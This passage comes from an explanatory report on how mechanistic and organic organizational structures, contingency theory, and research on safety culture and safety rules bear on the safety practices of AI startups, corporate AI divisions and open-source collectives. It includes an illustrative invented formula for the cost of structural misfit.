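# Mechanistic and Organic Organizational Structures and the Safety Culture of AI Developers

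## Mechanistic structure, organic structure and safety culture defined

A mechanistic structure relies on specialized roles, written rules, hierarchy and vertical communication. In an organic structure, people continually redefine their tasks, communicate laterally as readily as vertically, and give authority to whoever knows most about the problem. The terms come from *The Management of Innovation* (1961), Burns and Stalker's study of British industry. The book became a foundational work in contingency theory, which holds that the best structure depends on an organization's circumstances, such as its environment, technology and size. On that view, mechanistic structures suit stable conditions and organic ones suit changing conditions.

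AI developers fit the theory awkwardly. Their technology changes from month to month, which favors an organic structure. But their errors can also gravely harm people outside the company, and industries with that problem, such as nuclear power and aviation, rely heavily on written procedures, fixed duties and independent checks. A developer that organizes itself purely for change might dismantle those safeguards. The extent of the conflict depends partly on what the terms mean, and writers on organizations and writers on safety have both used them loosely.

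### What Burns and Stalker saw

Burns and Stalker studied about twenty British firms in the 1950s. Many were Scottish companies whose established products were losing their markets. These companies had joined a scheme of the Scottish Council, a development body, to move into electronics, a young and fast-growing industry. The firms set up laboratories, hired engineers and expected new products to follow.

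Often the products did not follow, more because established managers defended their status and influence against the newcomers in the laboratory than because firms were ignorant of the market. When a problem fitted nobody's job description, people passed it up to the head of the firm, who soon had too many. Or the firm appointed a liaison officer or a committee, adding to a mechanistic structure that was already coping badly. Textbook accounts tend to leave out the politics, though the later edition, Burns and Stalker (1994), has whole chapters on internal politics, status and the power of industrial scientists. An AI developer that responds to each new hazard by adding a committee could be making the same mistake.

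*The Management of Innovation* examines which firms could adapt commercially. It does not study safety or count accidents. For AI safety, it offers a vocabulary and some sharp observations about how problems get lost inside firms, but no evidence that either structure is safer.

Burns and Stalker described each system in a list of eleven features, including how it assigns responsibility. In a mechanistic firm, each role comes with precise rights, obligations and technical methods, so a person knows what to attend to and "what he does not have to bother with". In an organic firm, nobody may pass a problem "upwards, downwards, or sideways" as someone else's. One design engineer told them that when designers handed a finished design to production, the two sides passed responsibility for anything that went wrong back and forth. If a fault in a feature the designer had thought unimportant was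 reported back at all, it was much later, and by then it seemed like an annoyance caused by whoever had reported it.

Nobody is injured in that story, but it describes a common way for hazards to go unnoticed. An AI developer has the same kind of handover when the people who train a model pass it to the people who build a product on it. Burns and Stalker wrote less about a weakness of shared responsibility, which is that when everyone is responsible for a problem, no named person has to answer for leaving it alone.

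The lists also differ on communication. In mechanistic firms, superiors and subordinates communicate through instructions and decisions. In organic firms, people exchange information and advice, mostly laterally, and even conversations between ranks are more like consultation than command. When an employee sends a warning up a hierarchy, any manager along the way can stop it. Sending it laterally may get it to the right engineer within an hour, but the engineer is under no order to act on it.

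In a mechanistic firm, only the head knows the whole situation, which justifies the head's authority to reconcile the departments' differing aims. In an organic firm, anyone may have the relevant knowledge, and whoever has it takes the lead for as long as the problem lasts. At an AI developer, that person could easily be a junior researcher who has spent weeks trying to make a model misbehave.

Mechanistic firms insist on loyalty and obedience, while organic firms put a higher value on commitment to the task and to what Burns and Stalker called the "technological ethos" of progress and expansion. They thought that shared beliefs about the firm's values and goals compensated for the loss of hierarchy, which mechanistic firms use to monitor what people do. If they were right, an organic organization depends more on its culture, because fewer superiors are checking. But the beliefs they had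 in mind were about progress and growth, and caution is not in their list of characteristics for either type of firm.

Burns and Stalker hedged the distinction with several cautions that later users have tended to forget:

- The two systems are the ends of a scale, with intermediate stages between them. A firm may move back and forth as its circumstances change, and one firm frequently contains both.
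- Organic firms still have ranks. Seniority rests on expertise, and seniors often take the lead in joint decisions, although the presumption is that the best-informed person should.
- Organic firms make managers anxious. Many of those in the study never stopped worrying about what others expected of them, and all of them yearned for more definition at least some of the time. Burns and Stalker thought the organic form could not work without this unease.
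- Neither system is superior in all circumstances. They saw no reason for a firm in stable conditions to give up a mechanistic system.

They also explained why managers cannot relieve the anxiety simply by defining everyone's job. To divide the work into roles that fit together, managers must already know what all of it is, which requires rules "proved over a long time" and a task that stays the same. A bank's payments department may have both, but a team testing a kind of model that did not exist last year has neither, so any set of job descriptions it writes will be incomplete.

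### Three dimensions inside one pair

The terms "mechanistic" and "organic" each combine several separate dimensions of structure. A textbook-style summary from EBSCO describes mechanistic organizations as having centralized decisions, formal procedures and specialized functions, and organic organizations as the opposite in all three respects. Formalization is the extent to which roles, rules and procedures are written down and binding. Centralization is the extent to which people at the top make the decisions; under decentralization, people close to the work make them. Specialization is the extent to which each person does one narrow kind of work.

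Suppose an AI laboratory of sixty people has a single page of binding rules. One rule requires a fixed set of tests for dangerous biological knowledge before any model is released. Another allows any of the sixty to halt a release without asking a manager. Everyone takes turns writing code, running tests and answering complaints. This laboratory is formalized, decentralized and unspecialized. Its competitor has no written release policy, and the founder decides every release after hearing from separate teams for biology, cybersecurity and fraud. The competitor is unformalized, centralized and specialized. Neither is clearly mechanistic or organic, and advice to "become more organic" would mean something different in each.

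In *Structure in fives* (1980), the management scholar Henry Mintzberg treated specialization, formalization and decentralization as separate choices in the design of an organization. He also distinguished vertical decentralization, which passes power down to line managers, from horizontal decentralization, which shares it with non-managers. The difference matters a great deal for safety. A chief executive who lets product managers decide on releases has decentralized vertically, and may have moved the decision closer to the people with the most to gain from shipping. Letting safety researchers block a release is horizontal decentralization.

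Bundling several traits into each concept has also caused problems in research. *Examining Organic and Mechanistic Structures* (Kessler, Nixon and Nord, 2017) reviewed the empirical literature and found that researchers had measured the two concepts inconsistently, which may make their results hard to combine. A finding that "organic" firms do better at something may actually be about decentralized firms, or about firms with few rules. The textbook definition is also slightly off. EBSCO describes organic organizations as having low specialization, but Burns and Stalker's list of organic characteristics begins with the contribution of special knowledge to the common task. Their organic firms had many specialists, whose jobs had no fixed boundaries.

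### Safety culture and safety climate

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), coined the term "safety culture" in 1986 in its first report on the Chernobyl accident, but did not define it. The panel defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant receive, as an overriding priority, the attention their significance warrants.

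The panel divided safety culture into a framework, which management is responsible for, and the response of staff at all levels to it. Much of the framework is mechanistic. The panel wanted strong lines of authority, clear reporting lines, few and simple interfaces between units, and documented duties. It also wanted large organizations to have an independent internal unit that monitors safety and reports to senior management. But it held that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically, and it asked staff for "an inherently questioning attitude". The panel was therefore asking for features from both ends of Burns and Stalker's scale in the same nuclear plant.

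They had Chernobyl in mind, which shows why they thought rules alone were not enough. Because of a design fault, inserting the control rods to shut down the reactor could at first raise its power. Specialists had discovered this at another Soviet plant, Ignalina, in 1983. The chief design engineer informed the other plants and said that design changes would follow, but he made none. The operators at Chernobyl also did not know the nature and causes of a 1975 accident at a Leningrad reactor of the same type, because the operating organizations did not share such information. On the night of the Chernobyl accident, they could not bring the reactor to the power level prescribed for a test, so they changed the test conditions on the spot and continued.

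In 1986 the IAEA panel, like the Soviet authorities, put most weight on the operators' violations in explaining the Chernobyl accident. When it reviewed the accident again in 1992, it found that some of those acts had broken no rule, although it still judged critical actions by the operators to have been ill considered. It now concluded that the accident had resulted from a deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet organizations that designed, operated and regulated nuclear plants. Many of the requirements of a safety culture seemed to exist in the regulations, but nobody enforced them.

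The case supports the claim that a written rule differs from a working habit, which should also be true for AI developers. The rest of the nuclear model is harder to apply to them, because a nuclear plant runs one physical process for decades, under a regulator and with known ways to fail. The panel could therefore say with some confidence which duties to document. The concept of safety culture is also unclear. The 1992 review traced the accident to a lack of safety culture, but it also listed that lack as one contributing problem alongside poor safety analysis, weak independent review and bad procedures. If the term covers all of these problems, it cannot explain them.

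A narrower definition avoids some of this. In this report, safety culture means the shared assumptions and habits that determine how an organization treats hazards. The panel called safety culture "attitudinal as well as structural", but this definition leaves out structure, because including it would make it true by definition that structure affects safety culture.

Safety climate is employees' shared perceptions of how much safety counts, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. The idea goes back to a study of 20 Israeli factories that Dov Zohar published in 1980, as Judge, Mosher and Simpson note in *Use of Exploratory Factor Analysis to Identify Factors Influencing Safety Climate*. In *Safety Climate in Organizations*, Griffin and Curcuruto (2016) described climate as a snapshot of the surface at one moment, and culture as lying underneath, in assumptions that people find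 harder to put into words. They added that researchers and practitioners often confuse the two, and that many studies of "safety culture" have used climate questionnaires.

This confusion makes safety climate harder to measure well. Griffin and Curcuruto reported that earlier reviews had found more than fifty different variables in safety climate questionnaires. They also cited Sharon Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis of 22 studies, in which questionnaires limited to perceptions tended to predict accidents better than those that also covered attitudes and other matters. Researchers usually test such questionnaires against accidents and injuries at places such as factories, mines and hospitals. AI developers have no obvious equivalent, because their models seldom physically harm staff. A high score on a climate survey would show what employees believe about their company, but not whether those beliefs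 are correct.

If any researcher at a laboratory may halt a release, that right is part of the laboratory's structure. If nine in ten employees say in a survey that management would welcome such a halt, their shared perception is part of its climate. Its culture is what people do in practice, such as when a new researcher has an odd test result late on the evening before a launch and no proof that it matters.

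### Westrum's types

The American sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organizational cultures by how they handle information, especially information about problems. He thought leaders shape this through their preoccupations, which staff infer from rewards and punishments. In a *pathological* culture, leaders care about personal power, and people hoard information or use it as a weapon. In a *bureaucratic* culture, they care about rules, positions and departmental turf, so news moves through the standard channels even when those are too slow. In a *generative* culture, people concentrate on the mission and get information to whoever needs it. DORA's *Generative organizational culture*, a guide from a research program on software delivery, calls the three cultures power-oriented, rule-oriented and performance-oriented. The cultures in its table differ most clearly in how they treat messengers, whom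 pathological organizations punish and bureaucratic ones neglect.

Westrum's bureaucratic type overlaps with mechanistic structure, and his generative type with organic structure, but the two sets of types describe different things. A startup with no rules and a flat organization chart can be pathological if the founder is hostile to anyone who brings bad news, while a rule-bound organization can be generative if its staff use the rules to get warnings to the right people. Westrum's evidence was more limited than the popularity of his scheme suggests. He had many case studies, from hospitals, aviation and the armed forces, but he acknowledged that systematic tests were rare and that some had failed to find the expected link with medical outcomes.

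Other writers have ranked the types as stages of development. *Methodology for the Determination of a Process Safety Culture Index* describes the version that Hudson proposed in 2003, with five stages: pathological, reactive, calculative, proactive and generative. At the calculative stage, management systems drive safety and managers impose data collection. At the later stages, the workforce takes more of the initiative. The model assumes that one culture is best for every organization, whereas Burns and Stalker denied that there was one best structure. Both positions could be right, since one concerns culture and the other structure, but anyone who equates "generative" with "organic" is again assuming that one structure is best.

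### A warning against installing a culture

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, July 2026) warns AI developers against treating a safer culture as something a manager can introduce. (AUC, "area under the curve", is a common score for a model's accuracy.) Drawing on the sociologist Susan Silbey, the paper criticizes engineers who treat culture like an operating system they can install. It argues that culture affects which safety actions people regard as possible and legitimate, but does not carry out those actions. For example, a junior pilot may feel entitled to overrule a senior one, but the decision will hold only if the organization has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a disaster.

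One of their examples is Silicon Valley Bank, which had a risk department and risk models. An internal stress test correctly showed that its bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, but the risk department responded by changing core assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and depositors withdrew their money until the bank collapsed.

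Kroll and colleagues were equally doubtful about appointing an official critic. Experiments with devil's advocates have found limited effects when the dissent is not authentic or when the rest of the team regards it as a formality. Critics need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Most of these conditions are structural, so a company can set them even though it cannot install a culture. For example, it can decide who is allowed to see test results and whom a manager may not fire.

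They synthesized evidence from accidents in other industries, including spaceflight, nuclear power, aviation and banking. They used AI cases only as illustrations and did not measure culture at any developer. They also rejected the idea that AI is so novel that safety has to start from scratch, though many AI safety researchers would disagree. The argument about culture does not depend on this point, because it concerns how people in organizations respond to warnings, and AI developers are also organizations of people.

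### Three kinds of AI developer

Three kinds of developer differ enough to need separate treatment. This report defines them by who owns the organization and who belongs to it. It leaves structure out of the definitions because whether startups, for example, are more organic is a question to investigate.

A *startup* is a young, independent company whose main business is AI and which is funded by investors or early sales. Some startups grow into laboratories with thousands of employees and are no longer startups in the ordinary sense, though their founders and early habits may remain. An *AI division of a large technology company* is a unit inside a firm that also earns money from other products. The parent company provides its budget, its lawyers and usually many of its rules, and executives outside the division can overrule it. An organization can change from one kind to the other, as DeepMind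 did when Google bought it in 2014.

An *open-source collective* is a group that builds models or datasets in public, largely through volunteers or loosely affiliated members. EleutherAI, which began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server, is a well-known example. Most members of a collective have no employment contract with it, so nobody can order them to run a test or dismiss them for skipping one. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is still not a collective, because its managers chose what to train, paid the people who trained it, and could have withheld the weights.

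## Does the best structure depend on the environment?

Startups, corporate divisions and open-source collectives work in different circumstances, so contingency theory implies that they should organize differently. Extending that advice to safety takes an argument with several steps:

1. Environments differ in turbulence, the speed and unpredictability of change in technology, markets and regulation.
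2. For each level of turbulence, some structure handles it best.
3. Organizations that have that structure, and so are in *fit*, perform better than those that do not.
4. Safety is a kind of performance.
5. Therefore the safest structure depends on the environment.

Few people would dispute the first premise, though researchers have disagreed about how to measure turbulence. Researchers have long studied the second and third, with mixed results. The fourth is the weakest, though it looks like a harmless point of definition.

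### What counts as turbulence

Ellis, Almor and Shenkar, in *Structural Contingency Revisited*, collected dozens of definitions of environment, technology and uncertainty from empirical studies of the theory, nearly all published between 1960 and 1991. Some researchers counted the countries a firm served or the hospital patients with more than one diagnosis. Others asked how fierce price competition was, or how often a firm brought out a new product. Ellis and colleagues sorted the definitions into four groups: how many factors a decision maker has to consider, how diverse the factors are, how closely they are connected, and how much they change. They argued that only change makes decision makers feel uncertain, and that this feeling, more than the environment itself, leads them to reorganize.

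If that is right, a developer will reorganize for the changes its managers notice. *Organization Decision-Making and the Market Environment* (2025) provides some evidence that perceptions matter. It found that authority within the organization was more decentralized where people perceived more competition in the market, after controlling for a range of individual, organizational and external factors. But an AI developer's managers can watch their competitors closely and still miss a change in what their own model can do.

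The British organization theorist John Child distinguished three components of environmental change: how often it happens, how different each change is from the last, and how irregular the overall pattern is. A developer that releases a slightly better model every two months faces frequent change, but last year's safety tests may still work. A developer that releases a model every two years may find that the new one has an ability no earlier model had, and that nobody has written a test for it. The second developer has the harder safety problem, even though its market is less turbulent.

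### Ten firms in three industries

Much of the early support for the second and third premises came from Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch of Harvard Business School, whose book *Organization and Environment* (1967) also gave contingency theory its name. Lawrence and Lorsch compared ten firms in plastics, food and containers, industries they chose for their very different environments (Hinings, Greenwood and Meyer, 2018, *Dusty Books?*). According to Talking About Organizations, a podcast on classic management texts, they also published an article that year on six firms, based on questionnaires and interviews with senior executives.

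Burns and Stalker had mostly described whole firms. Lawrence and Lorsch looked at departments, because each one deals with a different part of the environment: researchers with science, salespeople with the market, and production managers with technical and economic constraints. They used the term *differentiation* for the differences between departments, and assessed it on four dimensions:

- how formal the department's structure was
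- how long its people waited for feedback on their work
- how its managers dealt with people
- which goals it pursued.

*Integration* meant getting the departments to work together. Lawrence and Lorsch regarded differentiation and integration as "essentially antagonistic", since departments that work in different ways are harder to coordinate.

In the successful firms, departments differed as much as their surroundings required, and the firm's means of coordination matched those differences. Simple arrangements were enough when departments were much alike, but firms whose departments differed widely needed more, such as project teams, designed incentives, or *integrators*, people whose job was to link departments. The weaker firms had too little coordination, too much, or the wrong kind. Buteau, in *Lessons from Paul R. Lawrence and Jay W. Lorsch*, reports that successful plastics firms,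 in an uncertain industry, combined high differentiation with high integration, while successful container firms, in a stable industry, had less differentiation. Buteau adds that in the more successful organizations, integrators owed their influence to competence and knowledge more than to rank.

The study supports a modified second premise, that the environment calls for different structures in different parts of a firm. For an AI developer, this suggests that the group inventing new training methods and the group testing models before release should probably work differently, and that someone both groups respect should have the job of connecting them.

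But ten firms is a small sample, and comparing successful and unsuccessful firms cannot easily show whether the structure or the success came first. A profitable plastics company can afford full-time integrators, so its success may have paid for its structure. It also matters for the fourth premise that Lawrence and Lorsch were studying economic performance.

### Size, and how firms regain fit

Structure is related to an organization's size as well as its environment. In the 1960s, the Aston Group, a team of researchers led by Derek Pugh in Birmingham, England, measured structure on continuous scales instead of sorting organizations into types. In a study of 46 organizations in the area, they found that larger ones were generally more specialized, standardized and formalized, and less centralized.

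These results suggest that the features of mechanistic structure don't always occur together. Larger organizations tend to have more written rules, which is mechanistic, but their top managers also make a smaller share of the decisions, which is organic. If AI developers follow the same pattern, a laboratory that grows from sixty people to three thousand will write many more procedures even if its technology keeps changing. However, the Aston findings describe how larger organizations are structured, and do not show that formalizing makes a growing laboratory safer or improves its performance.

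That link to performance is central to the version of the theory that Lex Donaldson defended. Donaldson (1987), in *Strategy And Structural Adjustment To Regain Fit And Performance*, proposed a model that he later called SARFIT, for "structural adaptation to regain fit". A firm begins in fit, but its circumstances change, perhaps because it grows or adopts a new strategy, and its structure no longer suits them. When performance has fallen far enough, managers change the structure, and the firm regains fit and performs well again.

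The model addresses the criticism that contingency theory is static, since it explains why firms reorganize and why they often do so late. In the model, falling performance prompts firms to reorganize. A founder who still approves every decision at a company of five hundred people will see projects stall and customers leave, and will eventually delegate. The model works less well when the harm from a bad structure is slow to appear.

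### Objections to the theory

Early studies supported contingency theory, but later ones did not consistently, and Ellis and colleagues judged that refinements to the theory had not helped. The mixed results may be partly due to measurement, because researchers had no consistent measure of the environment or, as Kessler and colleagues found, of structure. Studies that measure both loosely may miss a real connection between them.

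Defenders can therefore fairly reply that mixed results do not refute the theory, but the supporting studies used the same assortment of measures, so their evidence is weaker too. It would be better to measure the parts of structure, such as decentralization and formalization, separately. Foss, Lyngsie and Zahra, for example, argued that decentralized firms are better at discovering and realizing business opportunities, and that formalization strengthens the effect. A researcher who scored firms on a single organic scale, adding points for decentralization and subtracting them for written rules, could have missed that combination.

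Child raised a different objection in a 1972 article on what he called strategic choice. He argued that people in power, not the environment, design organizations, and that their own preferences include keeping their power. They can also choose part of their environment by entering one market and avoiding another. An AI developer chooses some of its turbulence when it decides to compete to build the most capable model instead of selling a narrow product to hospitals.

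Donaldson gave up part of both positions in his reply. Managers do choose, but a firm in misfit performs worse, and poor performance pressures them to adopt a structure that fits. The pressure depends on how long the firm can survive performing badly. A startup with three years of funding can keep an unsuitable structure for longer than one that depends on this month's sales. Astley and Van de Ven (1983), in *Central perspective and debates in organization theory*, treated the opposing theories in disputes like this one as contradictory sides of the same issue, rather than choosing between them.

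Child's point is partly good news for safety, because advice about structure is useful only if organizations have some choice over it. A board can let its safety team see every test result, whatever its competitors do, but it can also restrict that access.

Another explanation, from institutional theory, is that organizations adopt structures that regulators, investors and peers regard as proper, whether or not these help with the work. The organizational scholar Hoffman described firms as choosing from a narrow set of legitimate options. Some of the pressure to conform comes from rules, and some comes from uncertainty, because managers who do not know what works copy someone who seems to know. Managing Research Library's *contingency theory* lists power and historical accident as further influences on what firms do, and notes that as such explanations became more influential, organization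 theorists came to study the link between structure and performance comparatively rarely.

When organizations imitate one another, the fact that many share a structure is weaker evidence that it works well. For example, several AI developers might publish similar safety frameworks, which are policies stating which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards and decisions. They might have found independently that such policies prevent harm, or they might have copied the first developer to publish one, and the resemblance alone is not enough to tell which happened. Some structures may still work better than others, since whether a structure was copied does not determine how well it works.

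### Nine financial firms

*Approaching Emergent Risks* (McGee, 2024) is a small test of the two theories at financial firms that use AI. In the summer of 2023, McGee interviewed one person at each of nine British firms about how the firm managed the risks of AI. McGee expected contingency theory to explain the differences between the firms and institutional theory to explain the similarities.

The differences corresponded to how each firm used AI. One asset manager avoided it. Four firms had added AI to processes they already ran, mostly models for predicting investments, and had left their risk management unchanged. Their tests and human overrides already covered opaque models, and one developer said such models had been around for thirty years. Another four used AI for new purposes, such as summarizing client calls or auditing financial advice, and had changed their procedures. Between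 them, they had introduced more frequent audits, teams that mixed developers with risk experts, and software to make models easier to explain. All four had also made contingency plans for system failures.

Other practices were much the same across the sample. Firms tested models extensively and had people check AI outputs. They also divided the work of managing risk similarly. The developers and product managers closest to a model did most of this work, while separate oversight teams wrote the procedures and conducted audits. McGee attributed much of this similarity to regulation, especially the demand for clear accountability after the 2008 financial crisis, but thought regulation could not fully explain it.

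This arrangement is both decentralized and formalized, like the larger organizations in the Aston study. The interviews also suggest that the newness of an application matters, in addition to the industry's pace of change. All nine firms worked in the same sector, but only those with new applications rebuilt their procedures.

McGee's findings cannot show that any of the firms had a good structure. McGee collected no figures on losses or incidents, none of the interviewees worked in a risk team, and no firm in the sample used AI for high-risk purposes. A firm that kept its old procedures may have had a structure that suited its environment, or it may not have had an accident yet. Financial firms also answer to a strong regulator with detailed rules about models. Where AI developers face fewer such rules, they are under less regulatory pressure to adopt similar structures, though perhaps more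 likely to copy one another because they are uncertain what works.

### From performance to safety

There is a reasonable case for the fourth premise. Preventing accidents is work that people can organize well or badly. Contingency theorists have also looked at outcomes other than profit. Russo and Harrison (2005) argued that a good fit between an organization's design and its tasks can improve its ecological performance. They thought it more useful to examine specific features, such as who reports to whom, than broad types of structure. The idea of fit can presumably apply to dangerous AI models if it can apply to pollution.

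But the conclusion follows only if "performance" means the same thing throughout. Lawrence and Lorsch studied economic performance, and *Return on Assets Loss from Situational and Contingency Misfits* measures the cost of misfit in lost return on assets. Even if these studies are right that firms make more money when their structures fit their markets, and even if safety is a kind of performance, the structure that earns the most money may not be the one that prevents the most harm.

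There are several reasons to expect the two to differ, and the first is feedback. In Donaldson's model, managers reorganize when they see performance fall. They see sales figures every month, but a severe accident might happen once in twenty years, and until then a developer with a dangerous structure looks much like one with a safe structure. Near misses could provide an earlier signal, but only if people report them and managers count them as bad results.

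The losses also fall on different people. A developer that is slow to release a product loses its own revenue. If its model helps a criminal attack a hospital's computers, the patients bear much of the loss. Lawsuits and lost customers shift some of that loss back to the developer, but perhaps only a small part, and years later.

Average performance is a worse guide to safety than to profit. A firm that launches ten products can prosper if three succeed, but a hundred harmless releases do not make up for one that causes a catastrophe. A loose structure that produces many good ideas and an occasional terrible decision might therefore be excellent for business but unacceptable for safety.

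Finally, hazards may change at a different rate from the market. Lawrence and Lorsch divided the environment into science, the market and production, none of which is the same as danger. The chemistry of a known poison doesn't change, so a rule against explaining how to make it can stay in force for a long time, but the tricks people use to get a model to explain it anyway may change every week. The same developer faces both the stable hazard and the changing tricks, and they may call for different ways of working.

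The safest structure probably depends on which hazards an organization faces and how fast they change. An AI developer cannot determine what that structure is from evidence that organic firms prosper in turbulent markets.

### An invented example

A simple formula shows how large the gap between market fit and safety fit can become. Let S be a developer's structure on a scale from 0 (fully mechanistic) to 10 (fully organic), and let S* be the best structure for some purpose. The loss from misfit is then:

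loss = k(S − S*)²

The number k sets the size of the penalty for misfit. The penalty grows with the square of the distance, so being two steps away carries four times the penalty of being one step away. All the numbers below are invented, the units are arbitrary, and a single scale can't show the separate choices about rules, decisions and specialization.

Suppose an AI developer sells into a fast-changing market. The best structure for output is 8, and k is 1. The best structure for safety is 3, because the developer's most serious hazards call for fixed tests and independent checks. Safety failures do serious harm, so k is 4 for safety.

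| Structure (S) | Output loss | Safety loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, the best for output | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 4, the best compromise | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 3, the best for safety | 25 | 0 | 25 |

At 8, the developer fits its market perfectly, but its total loss is five times that of the best compromise. A researcher who measured only commercial success would miss this loss and might recommend the developer's structure to others. The best compromise is the average of the two best structures, weighted by how much each kind of misfit adds to the loss: (1 × 8 + 4 × 3) ÷ 5 = 4.

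Now suppose the developer bears only a twentieth of the safety loss and outsiders bear the rest. Its managers would act as if k for safety were 0.2 instead of 4, and their best structure would be about 7.2. They could be careful, well informed and honest, and still choose a structure with a total loss of about 70. If they learned from experience as Donaldson described, they would learn mostly about output, because the output loss would appear in their accounts every month.

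The example depends heavily on the assumption that the best structure for safety is 3, and turbulence might change that number. If new kinds of models quickly make fixed tests obsolete, people may need more freedom to investigate. The best structure for safety might then rise to 6, which would move the best compromise to 6.4 and lower the total loss to 3.2. But if rapid change mainly causes rushed engineers to make more mistakes, they may need stricter checks. The best structure for safety might then fall to 1, which would move the best compromise to 2.4 and raise the total loss to 39.2. Both scenarios are plausible, and contingency theory alone is not enough to determine which is right.

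Following Lawrence and Lorsch, the developer could also give its groups different structures, running research at 8 and release testing at 3. If each group's structure affected only that group's purpose, both losses would be zero, but coordinating two groups that work very differently would add a loss of its own. Separating them would be better as long as this added loss was less than 20, the total loss from the best compromise. Lawrence and Lorsch expected conflict between departments even in well-coordinated firms, so the added loss would include arguments between researchers who want to release a model and testers who have not finished testing it.

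## What written rules and procedures do for safety

When testers want two more days and researchers want to release today, a written rule can settle the argument. If no model may ship until a named set of tests is complete, the tester only has to point out that the tests aren't finished. They don't have to prove that the model is dangerous or be more persuasive than a senior colleague. The rule has the most authority if the organization wrote it before knowing which launch it would delay.

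Formalization also preserves some of what departing staff have learned. A team that finds a model answering dangerous questions more readily in Welsh than in English can add Welsh to its list of tests, so next year's team doesn't have to rediscover the problem. Formalization also makes results easier to compare, because if two groups test two models in the same way, a difference in scores is probably due to the models rather than the testers.

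But people may complete a form only because someone will check it. A procedure written for a chatbot may miss the main hazards of a model that can operate a computer. A tester who spends the week documenting eighty required tests has less time to follow up one strange answer that none of them covers. Managers who don't see the work up close may mistake all of this for diligence.

### Enabling and coercive rules

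*Two Types of Bureaucracy* (Adler and Borys, 1996) tried to explain why studies of formalization contradicted one another. Some had linked written rules to alienation among blue-collar workers and lower job satisfaction among social service workers, while others had linked them to higher satisfaction among forest rangers and physicians. Adler and Borys argued that researchers had paid too little attention to what kind of rules people worked under, as opposed to how many. They distinguished *enabling* rules, which help employees master their work, from *coercive* rules, which managers use to extract effort and compliance from people they distrust.

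Adler and Borys borrowed the distinction from the design of machines. By the 1970s, Xerox copiers had become so complicated that users would walk away from a paper jam. Xerox gave up trying to make its copiers impossible to misuse and redesigned them so that users could see how they worked and clear jams themselves. Adler and Borys identified four features of such equipment and applied them to procedures.

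| Feature | Enabling procedure | Coercive procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Users can fix problems, which prompt a revision of the procedure | Managers treat any deviation as suspect |
| Internal transparency | Users get the reasons, good examples and feedback on their work | Users get a list of duties |
| Global transparency | Users can see how their task fits into the whole | Users see only their own task |
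| Flexibility | Users can choose among routes, with guidance | A superior must approve every skipped step |

One of the firms studied had earned an international quality certificate. Its engineers wrote the procedures, and workers had to sign them like contracts. The workers thought the procedures were meant to protect their superiors, and they invented secret workarounds. At another firm, engineers under time pressure were secretly skipping steps in the process for changing a design. A task force found that some of the steps could safely be skipped, so it wrote four versions of the process, with guidance on choosing between them. Engineers could then take the shortcuts openly, which matters for safety because a secret shortcut leaves a false record of which checks took place.

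Managers can undermine even well-designed procedures by misusing them. One company built a tracking system to make engineering changes more visible, but some managers used it to cajole their own engineers and disparage rival departments. A senior manager had to insist that the procedures were "tools, not weapons".

The distinction between enabling and coercive rules adds two types to Burns and Stalker's organic and mechanistic organizations. In Adler and Borys's scheme, an organic organization has few rules, which are enabling, and a mechanistic one has many, which are coercive. An autocratic organization has few rules but is still coercive, like a startup whose founder simply gives orders. An *enabling bureaucracy* has many rules that people find useful. Their model for it was NUMMI, a California car plant that used Toyota's methods, where workers timed their own tasks, wrote the standard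 method in great detail and proposed improvements to it. An AI developer could therefore have many procedures without stifling its researchers. Adler and Borys also cited a meta-analysis in which formalization was mostly associated with more innovation in manufacturing and for-profit firms.

However, their theory is about employees' attitudes, and employees may be happy with a procedure that lets hazards through. Adler and Borys also acknowledged that enabling rules are not possible when an organization's goals diverge from its employees'. A release rule exists partly for such times, when a team badly wants to ship. Letting the team skip tests it considers unnecessary would be enabling, but the team has a reason to misjudge which tests are necessary. It may work better to make the tests compulsory and design the instructions for running them in the enabling way.

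### Two models of safety rules

Safety researchers have had a similar dispute. *Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013; this is a different Borys) reviewed research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and contrasted two views of them. On the top-down view, rules are fixed and comprehensive limits on what workers may do, and managers should suppress violations. On the bottom-up view, experienced workers make and remake the rules, and much of their skill is in adapting them to situations that the rule-writers didn't foresee.

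*Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism* (Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues, 2022) sets out the strengths and weaknesses that Hale and Borys listed for the top-down and bottom-up views of rules. Top-down rules are easy for novices to follow and for regulators to check. But managers who hold this view seldom revise a rule until there is an accident or the work changes a lot, and they deal with exceptions by adding more rules. The bottom-up view makes better use of experience, but changes to the rules are hard to see, so novices have trouble learning them and outsiders can't tell an expert's deviation from a careless one. *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) describes the resulting double bind for workers, who may follow a procedure when they should have adapted it, or adapt it and get it wrong.

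Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues looked for both views in a Dutch air force squadron of 55 people. They interviewed twelve members and collected 33 situations in which goals such as safety, productivity and compliance conflicted. The official approach was top-down in all 33. In 22, the squadron had developed an informal routine for coping. For example, an official request for training land took at least two weeks of paperwork, so crews put the necessary information on a single page, which the rules allowed. In nine cases the squadron hid its routine from outsiders. None of the routines had become part of the official rules, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone had tested the routines for new risks.

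The researchers picked this squadron because they thought it was good at improvising, and they rated each routine's success themselves rather than comparing accident rates. The study is therefore better evidence that rigid rules lead people to hide improvisation than that improvisation is safe. An AI developer could easily have the same problem. Engineers who find a way to run a two-day safety test in three hours may have cut waste or a step that would have caught a problem. If they expect a reprimand for changing the procedure, they will hide the change, and nobody else will be able to check whether the shorter test still works.

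Hale and Borys wanted organizations to combine the two views by continually monitoring and adapting their rules. That seems right for AI developers too, although the bottom-up view relies on experience that their staff may not have. A pilot can have flown one type of aircraft for ten years, but an AI developer's staff may be working with a model that is only six months old.

### Detailed procedures and treatment errors

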